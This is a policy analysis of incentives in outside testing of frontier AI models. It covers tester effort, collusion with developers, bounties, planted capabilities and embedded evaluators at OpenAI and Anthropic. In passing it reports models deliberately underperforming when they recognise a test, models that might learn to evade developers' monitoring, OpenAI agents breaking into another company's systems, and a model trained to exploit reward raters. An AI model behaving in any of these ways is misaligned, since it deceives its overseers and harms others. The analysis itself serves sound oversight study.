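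Testers may also lack skill. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that methods often work poorly when testers apply them to a different model or task. A team could have full access for weeks and still use a method that suits last year's model better than the one it is testing.

A developer that wants a clean result can also weaken the search, even if the tester is honest, by granting access late or keeping back its best scaffold. METR notes that outside testers may worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Models may also deliberately underperform when they recognise a test.

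All these causes lower d, and the regulator sees the same clean report in each case. Paying testers more for each find might overcome low effort, but it would not give them more days with the model or access to a scaffold the developer withheld.

### A clean report suits both sides

A clean report lets the developer release its model sooner, and a tester who shirks avoids the work of elicitation. Both benefit without agreeing on anything, just as a plant operator doesn't need to bribe an inspector who already plans to skip the inspection. The developer and the tester may even both believe the report is accurate.

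The effort condition applies to each additional piece of work as well as to the search as a whole. Suppose better elicitation would raise d from 23% to 83%, as in the earlier calculation, and would cost the tester an extra $60,000, mostly in staff time. If v is 20%, the extra work raises the chance of a find by 12 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a find is worth at least about $500,000 to the tester. If v is 2%, a find must be worth at least about $5 million.

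A tester paid a flat fee needs another motive to test thoroughly. Some may care enough about the danger, or about their reputation for discovering it, but an outsider can't easily tell which ones do. The calculation suggests that the motive has to be strong when dangerous capabilities are rare.

The developer may not know v. A plant operator often knows whether he is discharging waste, but a developer may be unable to find out what its new model can do without the same elicitation the tester is supposed to perform. This removes one of the protections against an advance agreement, because an offer to pay for a weak test is a warning sign only if the developer knows something the tester doesn't. It also makes short access hard to interpret, since a developer that allows a week of testing might be hiding something or might just be in a hurry.

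The developer can also benefit from not knowing what its model can do. If a thorough test might reveal a capability that would delay the release, a weak test lets the developer go ahead in good faith. But the developer may still know more than the tester about how to get the best performance from its models, as OpenAI did with the two settings for ARC-AGI-3.

### What testers say about access and payment

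METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations and reviews. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer therefore can't threaten to withhold a fee, but it could withhold access. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

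Like the auditors in Gujarat, a tester that depends on developers for early access could fear that reporting honestly would cost it that access. But at least one unfavourable verdict did not end a relationship. In May 2026, a review by METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In September, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic. However, the May review assessed a written argument, so it isn't direct evidence of how freely a tester can report a dangerous capability before a release.

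For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its Codex software. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Both sides understood informally that this review was for confidential material, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

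Participating developers gave METR broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR again needed the developers' approval for which non-public information it could disclose.

A tester with access to a model may still lack the best way of using it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed this was true and did not verify it independently. If a developer gave a false assurance of this kind, a regulator could read every log of the test and still not know that a better method existed.

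None of these reports and studies documents a bribe or a tester who deliberately tested a model badly. Most come from testers or developers describing their own work, and none was an investigation of misconduct, so they reveal little about how often either happens.

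## Which arrangements for AI testing deal with both failures?

Four questions apply to any arrangement for testing AI models: does the tester gain by looking hard, does it gain by reporting what it finds, does the arrangement block an advance agreement not to look, and could the tester and the developer defeat it by working together? For the plant inspector, a large enough reward made the answer to the first three yes. Most arrangements for AI testing offer no such reward and rely instead on rules, publicity or goodwill.

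In the earlier example, 20% of models can carry out a dangerous attack, and better elicitation raises the chance of discovery from 23% to 83%. A find must be worth at least $500,000 to the tester to justify that better elicitation. Suppose also that reporting the capability would cost the developer $100 million in delays and safeguards, and that an outsider would expose an unreported capability 10% of the time. The developer would then pay up to $90 million to hide a find.

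### Minimum inputs

A regulator could require a minimum number of days, attempts and tokens. In the example, the better search came from a larger token budget, so requiring that budget would close the gap whatever the tester's motives. A tester and a developer who agreed on a smaller test would also be breaking a rule, and the regulator would see this in the records.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a step in this direction. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits developers of the most advanced models to consider the software into which others may build a model, and "the computing resources available at inference time", meaning when the model is in use. This matters because an attacker can spend more than the tester did.

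The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test these models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exemption could reward a developer for offering poor terms, such as a week of restricted access, because qualified evaluators might turn them down.

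The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and developers may show that they comply in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models began on 2 August 2026 and include demanding access to the models.

Requiring minimum inputs, such as a set number of tokens, rules out only the laziest tests. A tester can use all the required tokens on last year's scaffold, and a developer who wants a clean report has no reason to object. The requirement also doesn't reward anyone for reporting a problem they find.

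### Published methods

If testers had to publish their methods and budgets, outsiders could see which techniques the testers left out and try them, which would make missed capabilities more likely to be exposed. With no reward for finds, the expected penalty for a miss has to supply the full $500,000 incentive. The penalty for each exposed miss must therefore be $5 million if outsiders expose 10% of misses, but only $1 million if they expose half.

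Some testers may have that much to lose. METR received commitments of about $71 million from funders in the six months to August 2026, presumably because they trust its work. A published record also protects a diligent tester. If a technique later succeeds, the record shows whether the tester had neglected it or nobody had yet invented it.

*Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to defend the assumptions behind their tests. The paper concedes that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a strict regulator might have to reject a lot of honest tests.

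Testers can publish the limits on their access as well as their methods. For its pilot with four developers in early 2026, METR stated that the companies had not removed any information important to its conclusions, except as noted in its report. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans to disclose more about its assessment at OpenAI, which starts in December 2026. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it promises to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

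Publication has less effect on a tester that has found something and wants to hide it. Full transcripts would reveal the finding, but they shouldn't be published if they contain a working cyberattack. A regulator would have to read those transcripts in private and would need staff who could understand them.

### Several testers

Two testers who each have a 23% chance of finding the capability will find it 41% of the time between them, and four will find it 65% of the time. One thorough tester does better than all four, at 83%. The figures for two and four testers assume that their mistakes are unrelated. If they all use the same scaffold, a second test may add almost nothing.

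A second tester also reduces what the developer would pay for the first one's silence. If the second has an 83% chance of finding the capability and reporting it, the developer would pay the first only about $15 million to stay quiet, instead of $90 million. If the second is a weak tester with a 23% chance, the developer would still pay about $69 million. As with Mishra's two inspectors, this protection disappears if the developer can strike a deal with both testers at once.

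Having several testers doesn't always mean having a second opinion. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different task for each:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and its monitoring.
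- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

The four will check more than one could, but if METR misses something in the training run, the others will probably not be looking there.

### Paying for findings

A payer could offer $500,000 for each confirmed finding, enough to make the better elicitation worthwhile. This would cost an average of $83,000 per test. Testers could not easily invent findings, because someone else could rerun the attack.

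Honest reporting costs far more. To outbid the developer, the payer would have to offer $90 million for a finding, or about $15 million per test on average. Blocking an advance agreement to run the weaker test would take slightly more, $90.5 million. The effort saved by running the weaker test is tiny compared with what the developer stands to lose, so almost all of the cost comes from the threat of collusion.

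A reward of $500,000 would still be useful if most testers would refuse a bribe but can't afford a thorough search. The developer shouldn't pay it, because it would be paying for bad news about its own product and would have a strong reason to dispute each finding.

### Paying through a third party

AI developers could pay into a fund that chose and paid the testers, much like the central pool in Gujarat. A flat fee from the fund wouldn't reward testers for looking for problems, but it would remove one reason for them to hide what they found.

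Developers would still control access, and even METR, which charges them no fees, depends on them for it. A fund could stop developers from using access as a reward only if it could also require them to admit the tester it chose.

Nobody has settled who should pay for AI testing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that the problem was money and that evaluators needed a viable business model. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to assess it, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

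Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Future consulting work could easily be one of Tirole's hidden favours. Nonprofits avoid this conflict, but they depend on donors, who may not want to pay for routine testing year after year.

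### Planted capabilities

A regulator could also apply Rahman's idea of secret tests by giving testers a model with a planted capability or objective and seeing whether they find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated raters used in training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

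Three of the four teams found it. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, while the others also had access to its internal workings and training data. With only four teams, the true success rate for similar teams could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, so the result measures their skill more than how hard they would look in a routine test.

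To measure a tester's effort, the regulator would have to mix models with planted capabilities among the real ones and keep secret which are which. A tester that could tell them apart could search the planted models thoroughly, find 83% of the planted capabilities, and give every real model a less thorough search. The regulator would then estimate a 4% chance of a missed capability after a clean report, when the true chance was 16%.

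A plant must also resemble a model that is actually dangerous. A model that recites instructions for an attack when it sees a particular phrase would be too easy a test, because a tester who caught it might still miss an ability that appears only after a long attempt with good tools. A more realistic plant would be a model that a well-funded team had already shown to be dangerous, with that result kept secret. The regulator wouldn't need to alter the model, but it would have to choose one the tester had never seen.

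Planting dangerous capabilities for testers to find can make looking worthwhile when real ones are rare, as planted violations did for the inspector. But AI testers run far fewer tests than the inspector did. If plants raised the share of tests with something to find from 2% to 20%, a tester who ran 15 evaluations, METR's total, would have something to find in only about three. Even ten plants would give only a rough measure of a tester's success rate, since a tester who found eight of them could have a true rate as low as 44% or as high as 97%.

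The developer is also likely to know which models were planted, because testers normally reach a new model through the developer's systems. It could warn the tester, just as Rahman's worker could sell his instructions to the supervisor. A government institute that held copies of several models could run the exercise without telling the developer, but developers guard copies of their models closely.

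| Arrangement | Rewards looking? | Rewards reporting? | Blocks an agreement not to look? | How tester and developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum inputs | No, but rules out the cheapest tests | No | Only an agreement to skip required work | Spend the required budget on a poor method |
| Published methods | Yes, if exposure is likely and costly | Yes, on the same condition | Makes it riskier | Choose a weak method that looks thorough |
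| Several independent testers | Yes, if a tester loses by being outdone | Yes, if the other testers are competent | Yes, unless every tester joins | Include all the testers in the deal |
| Payment for confirmed findings | Yes, if large enough | Only if it exceeds the developer's offer | Only if it is slightly larger still | Pay the tester more than the reward |
| Flat fee through a third party | No | No, but removes one reason to hide a find | No | Use access or later work as the bribe |
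| Secret plants | Yes, if finding them brings pay or future work | Only for the plants | Yes, if the tester can't identify the plants | Tell the tester which models are plants |

The strongest remedies for shirking are secretly planting flaws for testers to find and paying testers for what they find. The strongest remedy for concealment is using competent rival testers. The arrangements that companies adopted in late 2026 make little use of these remedies.

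### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive their reports.

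The outside auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This makes the auditor more like Mishra's overseer, who checks the inspector, than a second inspector. An auditor could confirm that a company ran all its planned tests without asking whether better elicitation would have revealed more.

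Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to set standards among themselves. Each can therefore choose its own auditor, and the terms quoted from the accord set no minimum for the auditor's time, budget or access, so a company could comply with a very thin audit. The terms also don't specify who pays for the audit or whether the public sees the results.

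### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone beyond the accord by inviting evaluators to work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

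Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can object publicly without revealing what was removed, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. These terms are clearly better than those of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol test.

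METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish their results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic therefore decides both who evaluates it and which evaluators can publish without its permission.

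OpenAI's four assessors work under tighter limits. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others.

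Transluce will have six weeks and takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

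None of these arrangements rewards an evaluator for finding a problem or penalises it for missing one. They depend on organisations that already want to find problems, and they make it easier for those organisations to search.

### Does closer access cost independence?

The case for embedding evaluators is that some problems can't be found from outside. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR likewise warned that models might learn to evade a developer's monitoring, and that checking for this requires deep access to internal systems. In the hidden-objective exercise, the team with the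 least access failed, which also supports the case for embedding, though it was only one team.

Critics say the developer keeps too much control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

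Employees must also feel free to talk to evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an employee who fears dismissal will tell an evaluator less, which lowers the evaluator's d even without any agreement between the evaluator and the company.

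Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but says the programme falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

Multiplying the chance that a tester finds a dangerous capability by the chance that it reports what it finds shows how much independence is worth giving up for closer access. An outside tester that finds 23% of dangerous capabilities and reports them all would report fewer than an embedded tester that finds 83% and hides seven in ten of them. But if the outside tester could find 70%, the embedded one would have to report more than 84% of its finds to do better. The case for embedding testers is therefore strong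 when outsiders can see very little, and weakens as their access improves.

Closer access also doesn't guarantee a better search if evaluators have too little time or staff to use it. According to Mother Jones, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators, such as METR's team there, to bank examiners. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab.

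The right to describe restrictions offers some protection. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. If OpenAI refused only when the news was bad, readers would soon learn to treat a refusal as bad news. But companies also have legitimate secrets, so a single refusal is hard to interpret.

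This right is less useful against an evaluator that holds back to keep its access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't settled. An evaluator in that position has a reason not to annoy its host, even if nobody says so. If it chose not to ask for an awkward document that OpenAI would have declined to share, its published list of declined requests would be shorter, and OpenAI would look more open than it was.
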